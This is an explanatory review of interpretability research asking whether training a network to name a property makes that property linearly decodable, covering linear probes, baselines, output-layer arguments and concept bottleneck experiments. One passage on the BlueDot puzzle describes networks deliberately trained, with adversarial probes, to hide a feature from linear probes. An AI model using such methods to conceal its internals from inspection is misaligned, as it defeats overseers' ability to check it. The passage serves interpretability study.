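# Does training a model to name a property make that property linearly represented inside it?

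## What it means to name a property and to represent it linearly

A neural network learns from labelled examples by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The labels specify what the network should output but not how it should compute it. Interpretability research studies that computation by examining the numbers a network produces between its input and its output. Naming training is any training that rewards a network for outputting the correct label of a property, in words or through a separate output. One question in interpretability is whether such training also makes it possible for a simple linear rule to pick out the property from the network's internal numbers.

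In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained two kinds of network to grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects them from patients at risk of the disease. One kind of network learned only the grade, while the other also learned to output ten clinical findings, including whether the knee has a bone spur. Findings like these, which people have named and labelled in the training data, are concepts.

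A network trained only to predict the grade may still learn to detect bone spurs, because radiologists use spurs when they assign the grade. Training a network to name spurs could therefore create a new internal signal, or it could attach a label to a signal that was already there.

### Layers, hidden states and positions

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and produces another, called the hidden state at that layer. In the X-ray network, the output layer turns the last hidden state into a grade.

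A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a separate hidden state for every token position at every layer. Most current language models are transformers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, a transformer layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

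Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. In models that generate text from left to right, a position receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the word "cat" cannot depend on a question that comes later in the prompt. Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, information from an early layer can remain until the end even if no later layer uses it.

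The answer position is the token position at which the model is about to output the name. At this position, the output layer converts the last hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary. Because this conversion is linear, a correct answer requires some linear structure in the last hidden state. This requirement does not apply to earlier layers or other positions.

### The linear probe

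To look for a property inside a network, researchers usually fit a linear probe:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. It predicts "bone spur" if the score is above zero and "no bone spur" if it is below. If h = (1.5, 0.5, 3), w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe predicts a bone spur. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

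To fit w and b, the researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it, and stores each input's hidden state at one layer and position with its label. An optimiser then finds the w and b that minimise prediction error on some of these examples, and the researcher measures accuracy on the rest.

If X-rays of the same knee appear in both the fitting and the test data, the probe can score well by recognising the knee. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, with no queried word in both sets. They also chose the layer on separate portions of the data. Choosing the best of twelve layers after seeing the test results would have inflated their accuracies by only 0.001 to 0.019.

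### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim about a hidden state is that the information is present, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover the property from it. The pixels of the X-ray already contain the information about the bone spur, and *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property that is computable from the input.

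For a property to be linearly decodable, a linear probe must predict it better than suitable baselines on inputs the probe was not fitted to. A linear probe can fail this test even when the network contains the information, so its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. For example, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports an attempt to predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, and a more expressive probe with an attention mechanism reached 87.98%. The more expressive probe did no better than chance when its labels were random, which suggests that it was reading out information and not solving the task by itself.

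A third claim, specific to models that receive questions, is that the property is decodable before the model is asked about it. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this. For a context such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie" and a query about its tense, the claim is that a linear classifier can reconstruct the model's answer from the hidden state of the context alone.

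Acharya and colleagues show why the timing matters. They fitted probes at a word's own tokens in a sentence that asked nothing about the word, and at the answer position of a prompt that did. Their baseline was the best accuracy obtainable from crude facts about the word, such as its length and its set of letters. The last letter could be decoded at the word itself in all 16 models, but word length could not. The length probe beat the baseline by only 0.003 at the word's last token, compared with 0.383 at the answer position after three worked examples. Probing only the answer position would have suggested that the models store a word's length along with the word, but they seem to compute it when asked. This mistake is a serious risk when studying naming training, because such training acts directly on the answer position.

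The strongest claim is that the model uses the property. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image network that counts objects. They copied hidden states from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed to match the first image. In the final layers, linear probes decoded the count from the image patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' hidden states had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the prediction, even though the probes did poorly there.

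Even when a direction influences a model's behaviour, most of it may have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B by splitting the model's hidden state into many features. When they removed features that affected both the probe and the model's output, 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that mainly affected the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and removing random features flipped 1%.

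A high probe score shows that a property is linearly decodable at the layer and position where the probe reads, but not when the information arrived or whether any later computation uses it. A property is "linearly represented" only if it is linearly decodable along a direction that the model's own later computation also uses. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation for some settings, with known counterexamples. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a plain sum of concept directions cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. This problem affects properties that depend on who did what to whom, but not yes-or-no properties such as the presence of a bone spur.

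### Baselines for a probe score

Even the modest claim of linear decodability needs protection, since 90% accuracy means little without knowing what a probe could score for uninteresting reasons.

The simplest check on a probe is to shuffle the labels and fit it again. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that sorted texts into ten emotions scored 63.6%, and the same procedure with shuffled labels scored 10.6%, about chance. This rules out a broken test, but the probe could still be relying on a shallow cue. A classifier that saw only word frequencies, without a language model, reached 54.6%. The hidden layer therefore contributed about nine points beyond word frequencies, much less than the 53-point gap over shuffled labels.

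An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat because random weights still preserve much of the input, which a probe can pick up. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) could easily decode chemical properties by probing a network that designs molecules. A randomly initialised network of the same architecture gave nearly identical results, within 0.005 for drug-likeness, so the decodability came almost entirely from the architecture and input format rather than from training. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), by contrast, median probe accuracy across 164 properties rose from 0.653 on an untrained language model to 0.998 on the first trained checkpoint.

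Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe has learned the task on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags, unlike fully shuffled labels, but only by memorising words. They call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The hidden layer made the probe much better at memorising but barely improved its accuracy on real tags, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear.

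A weakness of selectivity is that control accuracy depends partly on the representation, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model.

### Three ways to supervise a name

Naming training comes in several forms, and they constrain the inside of a network to very different degrees.

In the loosest sense, a language model names a property by answering a question about it in words. The model reads an input and a question, and training lowers the loss −log P(correct answer), where P is the probability the model assigns to the right words. The gradient of this loss passes back through every layer, but the objective doesn't specify where in the model the property should appear or in what form.

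Designers can also give the network a separate output for the concept and add an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective alongside the main one:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The number λ sets how much the concept counts. When the separate output is a single linear layer, it acts as a linear probe trained together with the network, which adjusts its hidden state to make the probe more accurate. The concept should therefore become linearly decodable from the layer that feeds this output, at least on the training data. But the network need not use the concept output to predict the grade. Koh and colleagues note that the two outputs branch from a shared trunk, so overwriting the bone-spur output does not change the arthritis grade.

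The strictest form is the concept bottleneck model, whose prediction passes through a layer of named concepts. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to match its concept's label. For an X-ray x, the model computes concept values ĉ = g(x) and then the grade ŷ = f(ĉ), so the image affects the grade only through the concept values. Overwriting the bone-spur unit can therefore change the grade. The unit may still carry information beyond bone spurs, a problem known as leakage.

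### Four questions for every case

Decodability is measured at a particular layer and position. Naming a single best layer can mislead, because the ranking of layers may depend on the measure. In the language model ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer than at the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but higher selectivity at the second (31.4 against 26.0).

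One way to test the effect of naming is to check whether the property is more decodable than in a model that never learned to name it. For the two X-ray networks, Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on the grade-only network recovered the clinical findings less accurately than a bottleneck model output them. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) provides an unusually clean comparison, using small transformers that read strings of nested brackets. One group learned to name the type of the innermost bracket still open, and another learned to output the nesting depth. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type on the same inputs, which were balanced so that simple counts did not help predict it. At the third of four layers, before the output, the probe scored 0.961 in the networks trained to name the type and 0.543 in those trained to output depth, where chance was 0.5. In larger pretrained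 models, however, the difference vanished when Jiang compared checkpoints with equal accuracy on their own tasks. The effect of naming on hidden layers can therefore be large, but it can also reflect how far training has progressed.

Testing a probe on held-out examples from the same source doesn't show whether its result holds on new kinds of input, because those examples share the source's accidental correlations. In Acharya and colleagues' first test of letter counting, longer words in the sample tended to have higher counts. Word length alone predicted the count with 0.439 accuracy, compared with 0.311 for always guessing the most common count. A probe that relies on length would pass an ordinary held-out test on such data but fail on words where length doesn't track the count.

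To test whether a property affects a model's behaviour, researchers commonly delete the probe's direction from the hidden state and see whether the model gets worse. Jiang showed that this does not remove the property. In one small network that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, a new probe scored 0.988 after the deletion, against 0.987 before, because the same information also lay along other directions. Jiang then deleted direction after direction, refitting the probe each time, until the probe fell to chance or the process reached a fixed limit. In two pretrained models on the same task, removing all these directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Deleting only the probe's first direction had reduced it by less than 4%, which wrongly suggested that the models did not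 depend on this information.

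## What a correct answer guarantees about the final layer

Because the output layer is linear, a model that names a property correctly must make that property linearly decodable from the last hidden state.

### From two scores to one direction

Suppose a language model must answer "yes" or "no". For each of the two words, the output layer multiplies a list of weights with the last hidden state h at the answer position:

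score(yes) = w_yes·h

score(no) = w_no·h

The model prefers "yes" to "no" when the difference between the scores is positive:

(w_yes − w_no)·h > 0

Subtracting the "no" score from the "yes" score gives a linear probe on h with weights w_yes − w_no and a constant of zero. For example, if w_yes = (1, 2), w_no = (2, −1) and h = (1, 1), the scores are 3 and 1, and applying the weight difference, (−1, 3), to h gives the score difference, 2. A model that answers every question in a set correctly therefore separates the property linearly on that set, and a model that is right 95% of the time separates at least 95% of the cases. The probe needs no fitting because its weights are already in the model. On new kinds of input, it is as accurate as the model's own choice between the two words.

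The score difference also measures confidence. The model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the difference equals the log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)). If the model always gives the right answer at least nine times the probability of the wrong one, the score difference favors the right answer by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, for every hidden state. Training lowers the loss by increasing this margin, so it tends to open a gap between the "yes" and "no" hidden states.

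With more than two names, the argument applies to each pair. The hidden states for which the model scores "sadness" above every other emotion form a convex region with flat sides, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it.

A property named this way meets the definition of "linearly represented" at the last layer, because the output layer computes with the direction. It meets the definition only minimally, since the only later computation is choosing the word.

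### Normalisation, synonyms and longer names

Most transformers rescale the last hidden state, h, before the output layer. One common method, RMSNorm, divides h by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the score difference. A direction that includes the learned weights therefore also separates the unnormalised states, although the log-odds are linear only in the normalised ones.

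Layer normalisation, an older method, can also add a learned constant to each entry after dividing by the spread of the entries. The threshold between "yes" and "no" in the unnormalised state then shifts with that spread, and a flat boundary may no longer exist there. The guarantee always holds for the state after normalisation, so that is the safest place to test it.

A name that spans several tokens can change where the guarantee applies. "San Diego" and "San Francisco" both begin with "San", so a model can output that token correctly without having separated the two cities. The guarantee applies one position later, after the model has read its own "San". Similarly, if a model reasons in writing before it answers, the guarantee applies after the reasoning, not at the end of the question.

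If several words count as the same answer, the property may not be linearly separable in the final layer even when the model always answers correctly. Suppose the answer depends only on a number z in the hidden state, and the scores are 2z − 1 for "yes", −2z − 1 for "correct" and 0 for "no". The model outputs "yes" at z = 1, "no" at z = 0 and "correct" at z = −1. The affirmative answers lie on both sides of the negative one, so no threshold on z separates affirmative from negative.

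The guarantee applies to the word the model outputs, which matches the property only while the question stays fixed. A model may correctly answer both "Is the text written in English?" and "Is the text written in a language other than English?" Across a mixture of the two questions, the direction w_yes − w_no separates "yes" from "no" but doesn't separate English texts from other texts, because the correct answer for an English text is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

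### A property that is linear only in the last layer

The exclusive-or is a standard example of a property that no line can separate. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and is true when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe on the inputs would need weights w1 and w2 and a constant k that satisfy four conditions:

- k < 0, because (0, 0) is a "no";
- w1 + k > 0, because (1, 0) is a "yes";
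- w2 + k > 0, because (0, 1) is a "yes";
- w1 + w2 + k < 0, because (1, 1) is a "no".

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2k > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2k < 0. These cannot both hold, so no such probe exists. A line can classify at most three of the four cases correctly.

A network with one hidden layer solves the problem using ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The hidden layer has two units, a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and the output layer computes a − 2b:

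| x1 | x2 | Exactly one? | a | b | a − 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 on a − 2b always gives the right answer. The property is linear in (a, b), the last layer before the output, but not in (x1, x2), the layer before that. Since the network makes no mistakes, further training on the same labels would not reward making the property linear in an earlier layer.

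The same thing can happen in a transformer. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, the final score difference is a sum of contributions. With d = w_yes − w_no, and leaving normalisation aside:

d·(final state) = d·(initial state) + the sum over layers of d·(attention output + MLP output)

The training loss depends only on the total. The contributions may build up gradually, so that d already works as a probe halfway through the model, or the last MLP may supply nearly all of the total.

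### A trained network with one non-linear feature

The exclusive-or network was built by hand, so it doesn't show whether training produces anything similar. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a contest run by the AI safety teaching organisation BlueDot, provides a trained example. BlueDot trained a network on short texts to predict eight yes-or-no features at once, including whether the text mentions a food and whether it is phrased as a question. After one hidden layer, seven of the features were represented linearly. Contestants had to find the eighth and explain how the network represented it.

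*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* examines a frozen sentence encoder, which turns a text into 384 numbers, followed by a small trained network of five layers. Linear probes for one unusual feature, whether the text mentions a country, scored 0.99 at one hidden layer, 0.43 at the next and 0.96 at the one after that. A non-linear probe scored 0.96 at the layer where the linear probe scored 0.43, so the information was still there. Along one axis at that layer, the texts that mention a country lay in the middle, with the other texts on both sides. The arrangement was an exclusive-or with the food feature, so whether a high value on the axis counted for or against a country depended on whether the text mentioned food. Multiplying the value by +1 or −1 according to the food feature raised the linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93.

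*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* tested whether the network uses this arrangement. It found a plane in the 64-dimensional hidden state where country texts lie near the centre and other texts lie further out. Moving a text without a country towards the centre flipped the network's country prediction 82.1% of the time, and moving a country text outwards flipped it 99.2% of the time. The other seven predictions changed only about 1% of the time.

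The entry also traced the loss of the linear signal to the layer's ReLU. Just before the ReLU, a linear probe could still score highly on the country feature, mostly by using 53 units whose values were negative for nearly every text. The ReLU set those negative values to zero, so no later layer could use them. The next layer then rebuilt a linear signal from the distance to the centre.

BlueDot's network is a counterexample for middle layers, since BlueDot trained it to output all eight features and it predicts countries with about 96% accuracy. But it is poor evidence that such cases are common, because BlueDot presented it as an exception and the prize-winning contestant suspected that BlueDot had deliberately trained it to defeat linear probes at a middle layer.

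Other networks trained by contestants suggest that the linear form is the default in this architecture. *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* describes a similar network trained only to predict the eight labels. A module in that network confined three of the 64 units to a sphere or a helix. A linear probe at the same layer scored at least 0.9996 at ranking country texts above other texts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

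Removing the linear form was difficult. The contestant behind the prize-winning entry built a network that stored the country label in different units depending on three other features. A linear probe reached only 0.636 at that layer, while the network's own accuracy was 0.989. The contestant had to train adversarial probes alongside the network to find leftover copies of the label so that training could remove them. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* reports a failed attempt to hide the sentiment feature in a layer shared with the other features, where a linear probe still scored 0.93 despite a training penalty on the linear signal. However, all these networks are built on the same pretrained encoder, which may favour linear features.

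### Before the question arrives

Suppose a model reads a text and then the question "Is the text written in English?" Training the model to answer correctly makes the property linearly represented after the question. The hidden states of the text itself need not change, because the model may compute the answer only when asked, as with word length in the spelling experiments. The model can also name the language correctly when asked but not use the "yes" direction when it translates or summarises the text.

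Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, give an exact account of when the answer is linear before the question. They write f(s) for the final hidden state at the end of a text s, f(s, q) for the state once a question q follows the text, and g(y) for the output weights of token y. A model "can be linearly probed" for q if some fixed weights W and constants b reproduce its answer probabilities from the text alone:

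softmax(W f(s) + b) = the model's probabilities for the possible answers after s and q

Softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The equation must hold for every text, so it demands more than a probe with high accuracy. Marconato and colleagues prove that it holds if the question acts on the hidden state as a fixed linear map plus a constant:

f(s, q) = A f(s) + a

The matrix A and the vector a may depend on the question but not on the text. The score of an answer y is then

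g(y)·f(s, q) = (Aᵀg(y))·f(s) + g(y)·a

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The right-hand side is a linear probe on f(s), and its weights come directly from the output layer. The map only has to be linear in the directions that distinguish the possible answers.

Nothing so far implies that a given model has this property. Marconato and colleagues ask whether one model could have it while another with identical outputs lacks it. Such models can differ internally. For example, doubling every hidden state and halving every output weight leaves all the scores unchanged. A model's hidden state may also have directions that no score difference depends on, so changes along them don't affect the output.

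By their identifiability theorem, two models assign the same next-token probabilities to every text if and only if an invertible linear map connects the parts of their hidden states that affect the output, with a matching map for the output weights. The hidden states can differ in size. Linear maps preserve linear relationships, so either all models with the same output distribution can be linearly probed for a question in this way or none can, which is the result in the title. This requires the linear relationship to lie within the parts of the hidden state that affect the output.

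At the end of a text, the model's predictions for the next token determine the relevant part of f(s) up to a linear map. The language of the text strongly affects those predictions. The score difference between "Rome" and "Roma" is linear in f(s), and Marconato and colleagues suggest that such a direction could also encode the answer to "Is written in English or Italian?" This reasoning doesn't apply to a property that hardly affects the next word. Training a model to answer questions about such a property changes its predictions after the question, but the loss does not directly require its predictions before the question to change.

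The theorem applies only to the state that feeds the output layer, and its assumptions are strict. Marconato and colleagues note that real models may be too small to match the true distribution of text, and that a softmax gives every sequence some probability, though many sequences never occur. They also observe that language models have more linear structure than the theorem requires, which suggests that the architecture or the training algorithm contributes to this structure.

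Identical outputs are a much stronger condition than similar ones. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have almost the same output probabilities while no linear map comes close to connecting their hidden states. Their construction rearranges the groups of hidden states for different labels, along with the matching output weight vectors. As these vectors grow longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same answers, and they differ only in the tiny probabilities they assign to wrong answers.

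A model might arrange six labels around a circle, with three animals on one side and three vehicles on the other, so that a straight line separates animals from vehicles. If a second model alternates animals and vehicles around the circle, no straight line separates the two groups, yet its output layer can still pick out each label. Correct naming therefore guarantees a direction for each name, but not for a broader category that the model never had to name. Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences of this general kind between image classifiers that performed similarly well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

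### How training may favour a single direction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that next-token training favours linear structure, which could explain why researchers keep finding it even if correct outputs do not force so much of it. In their simplified model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each token, and a context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen".

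Part of Jiang and colleagues' argument involves only the output layer. In a context with hidden state f and output weights g, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are f·(g(king) − g(queen)), and those of "man" against "woman" are f·(g(man) − g(woman)). If these log-odds are equal in every context that leaves gender open, the two weight differences have the same product with every such f. They must then be identical within the space those hidden states span, so both pairs share a single gender direction there. The log-odds are equal if the concepts are statistically independent, an assumption that Jiang and colleagues recognise is restrictive.

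They therefore add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss. In a context that fixes gender, one word of each pair has a probability near zero, so training keeps pushing the two words' scores apart. If the context vectors stay fixed, training has to separate the same "male" contexts from the same "female" ones for every word pair. Gradient descent on this kind of loss is known to approach the single direction that separates the two groups by the widest gap, so the differences between the paired words' vectors all become parallel. If training also changes the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles to one another with equal lengths, the difference between the two context vectors turns towards that same direction.

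These theorems assume that each token reveals all its concepts, and they cover only a simplified part of the training loss. They also treat every context and token as a vector that training can adjust freely. A real transformer computes those vectors through many layers, which the theory does not model. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect linear structure next to the output, but it does not cover cases like the BlueDot network.

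In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between differences for the same concept. The cosine is 1 for parallel vectors, and the averages ranged from 0.971 to 0.997. The researchers then computed the average difference between the hidden states of the language model LLaMA-2-7B for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences. Of 27 directions derived from word pairs, the French–Spanish one matched this difference best, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

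## Knee X-rays and bird photographs: the 2020 concept bottleneck experiments

Researchers can't tell from the mathematics of the output layer how training a network to name a property affects the rest of the network, so they have to compare trained networks. Koh and colleagues ran the first such comparison on knee X-rays and repeated it on bird photographs.

### Labels for each knee, labels for each species

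The X-ray dataset has 36,369 entries from 4,172 patients. Each entry shows one knee at one visit, and no patient appears in both the training and the test data. The network predicts the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of arthritis severity, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels. Radiologists had also scored 18 clinical findings. The researchers dropped eight that were almost always absent. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee.

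Each X-ray has its own labels, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings. But radiologists scored most of the findings only in patients who met the usual threshold for arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The dataset records a zero for everyone else, so a network can get many labels right just by recognising a healthy knee.

The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. One crowdworker per photograph marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the labels were noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it, including crows whose wings were hidden. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. Because of the majority vote, a bird's labels depend only on its species,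 so a network that recognises the species could look up all 112.

### The architecture and three ways to train it

For the X-rays, the researchers used ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs. One linear layer computed ten concept values from its features, and a small three-layer network predicted a grade from those values. For the birds, they used a larger pretrained network, Inception-v3, to compute 112 concept scores, and a single linear layer to predict the species from those scores.

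Call the part from image to concepts g and the part from concepts to final prediction f. For an image x with true concepts c and true grade or species y, Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- Independent: g learns to minimise concept loss(g(x), c), and f separately learns to minimise task loss(f(c), y). During training, f sees only true concept values, but at test time it receives the predictions of g.
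- Sequential: g learns in the same way and is then frozen. After that, f learns to minimise task loss(f(g(x)), y), so it can adapt to the mistakes of g.
- Joint: f and g learn together to minimise task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ × concept loss(g(x), c). The task loss can therefore also change the concept values.

The ordinary network used for comparison differs from the joint model only in having no concept loss (λ = 0). It has the same architecture, including the narrow layer of 10 or 112 units. Its individual units aren't trained to match concepts, so reading them directly would be an unfair test. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that the units of a network trained on pictures of playing cards without a concept loss matched the concepts with 50.25% accuracy. A linear probe is fairer because it can combine units.

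### The central result

Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to the ordinary network and compared them with the concept values that the bottleneck models output. All of these errors come from held-out test images:

| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
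| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Ordinary network, with probe | 0.441 | 0.680 | 0.175 | 0.093 |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | not reported | 0.162 | not reported |

The X-ray errors are root mean square errors. The researchers rescaled each finding to a standard deviation of one, so always guessing the average would give a concept error of about 1. The bird errors are proportions of wrong answers.

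On X-rays, the average correlation between predicted and true findings was 0.84 for the bottleneck models and 0.72 for the probes. On bird photographs, the F1 score was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes. F1 doesn't count the many attributes that a model correctly marks as absent.

The X-ray result is good evidence that training a model to name a property makes that property easier to decode linearly. The researchers tried probes after every block of the ResNet and at the later layers, and the best one read from the final block. Like the probe, the bottleneck model's concept layer is a single linear layer on the ResNet's features. Both figures therefore describe a linear rule applied at roughly the same depth, and the main difference is whether the concept labels were also used to train those features. Encouraging interpretable features without concept labels did not have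 the same effect. Probes on a self-explaining neural network, which is designed to do this, had an error of 0.676.

Even on X-rays, the comparison doesn't show how much of the ordinary network's decodability came from learning to grade arthritis, because it didn't include a probe of the pretrained ResNet before its training on knees. The probes were also all linear, so they may have missed details of the findings that the ordinary network encoded nonlinearly.

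### What the bird labels taught

The ordinary network's species predictions show that it had the information about the birds' attributes. It named the right species in 82.5% of the test photographs. Looking up the attributes of the species it named would give no errors on those photographs, because the attribute labels depend only on species. Even if every wrongly named species differed from the true one in half of its attributes, the overall error would be 0.175 × 0.5 = 0.0875, still below the probe's 0.093. The real figure is probably much lower, because species that a network confuses usually look alike. The probe's higher error therefore reflects how the information was represented at the fully connected layer, the only layer the researchers probed, and not its absence from the network.

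The same shortcut makes the bottleneck models' low error hard to interpret. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species-level labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. A network that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82%. To reach 97%, a network has to predict the attributes typical of a species whether or not they are visible. Annotation mistakes explain some of the disagreement, but keeping only the annotations that the crowdworkers were certain about raised agreement to just 84%.

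Saralajew and colleagues also trained joint bottleneck models on both kinds of label. Concept accuracy was 94.8% with species-level labels and 80.2% with labels for each photograph. The models' score for ranking photographs with an attribute above those without it fell from 89 to 64, where chance is 50. The very low bird error reported in 2020 therefore holds up, but it depends heavily on how the researchers made the labels.

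*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether such models detect attributes, using 38,400 generated, realistic images of known species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Independent and joint bottleneck models with about 97% concept accuracy on the original test photographs detected the new attribute in only 41% and 34% of cases, respectively, compared with 94% for people. The models still reported the replaced attribute nearly half the time. Models trained on labels for each photograph did even worse, at 33% and 27%, so species-level labels can't be the whole explanation. In real photographs a blue crown nearly always comes with the rest of a blue jay, so neither kind of label does much to make a network learn the crown separately.

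### The multitask baseline

Unlike an ordinary network, a bottleneck model learns to name concepts, and its prediction has to pass through them. The multitask network in the 2020 experiments also learns to name concepts, but its prediction doesn't have to pass through them. Koh and colleagues gave an ordinary network an auxiliary loss that encouraged its last layer to be predictive of the concepts, and tried several weights for this loss. Of their models, this is the closest to simply training a network to name a property.

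The multitask model had the lowest species error, 0.162, and graded X-rays better than the ordinary network. Learning to name the concepts evidently helped with the main task. But Koh and colleagues don't report its concept error in the main text or the appendix, so we can't tell from their results whether the gain in decodability requires a bottleneck or only a concept loss.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* sets the multitask network aside because a radiologist can't improve its grade by correcting a finding. The network predicts the findings and the grade separately from the same hidden state, so overwriting a finding leaves the grade unchanged.

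Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, supply the missing comparison on other data. They fitted linear probes to ordinary networks and to networks that they had fine-tuned with an added concept loss, and compared both with joint bottleneck models. The figures below are average AUROC for the concepts, which is the probability of ranking an input that has the concept above one that lacks it:

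| Data | Ordinary network | Multitask network | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 30 concepts | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| Animal photographs, 85 attributes | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Chest X-rays, 13 findings | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.744 |

On the synthetic data, a concept loss without a bottleneck produced about half the gain. This may understate the effect of the loss, because the multitask networks used concept labels only during fine-tuning on a smaller validation set, while the bottleneck models used them throughout training.

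On the real images there was almost no gain. The animal attributes are fixed by species, as in the bird dataset, but here the probes on the ordinary network were already close to perfect. The chest X-ray results are less clear-cut. Most of the findings are rare, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to rare positives, was 0.170 for the ordinary network, 0.187 for the multitask network and 0.224 for the bottleneck model. So the large gap that Koh and colleagues found on knee X-rays does not hold in general. The gain from training a model to name a concept depends on how much of the concept the main task had already made linearly decodable, and on how hard the concept is to see.

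### Correcting concepts at test time

High concept accuracy doesn't show that f relies on the concepts, so Koh and colleagues tested this by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones and recomputing the final prediction. They corrected the X-ray findings in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on the validation data. Correcting two of the ten reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. So the concept values are linearly represented, and not just decodable, at least in this layer.

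Inserting the true concept values helped only when training had given the concept loss enough weight. In a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, compared with λ = 1 in the main model, it made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The model's units had drifted away from the concepts they were named after, and f had learned to use whatever information they contained instead, an example of leakage.

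The independent model had the highest grade error of the three before any corrections, but the lowest once all ten values were correct. That fits its training, in which f received only true values. In the other two schemes, f was trained on predicted values, which have a different distribution, so a true value can be unlike the inputs it was trained on.

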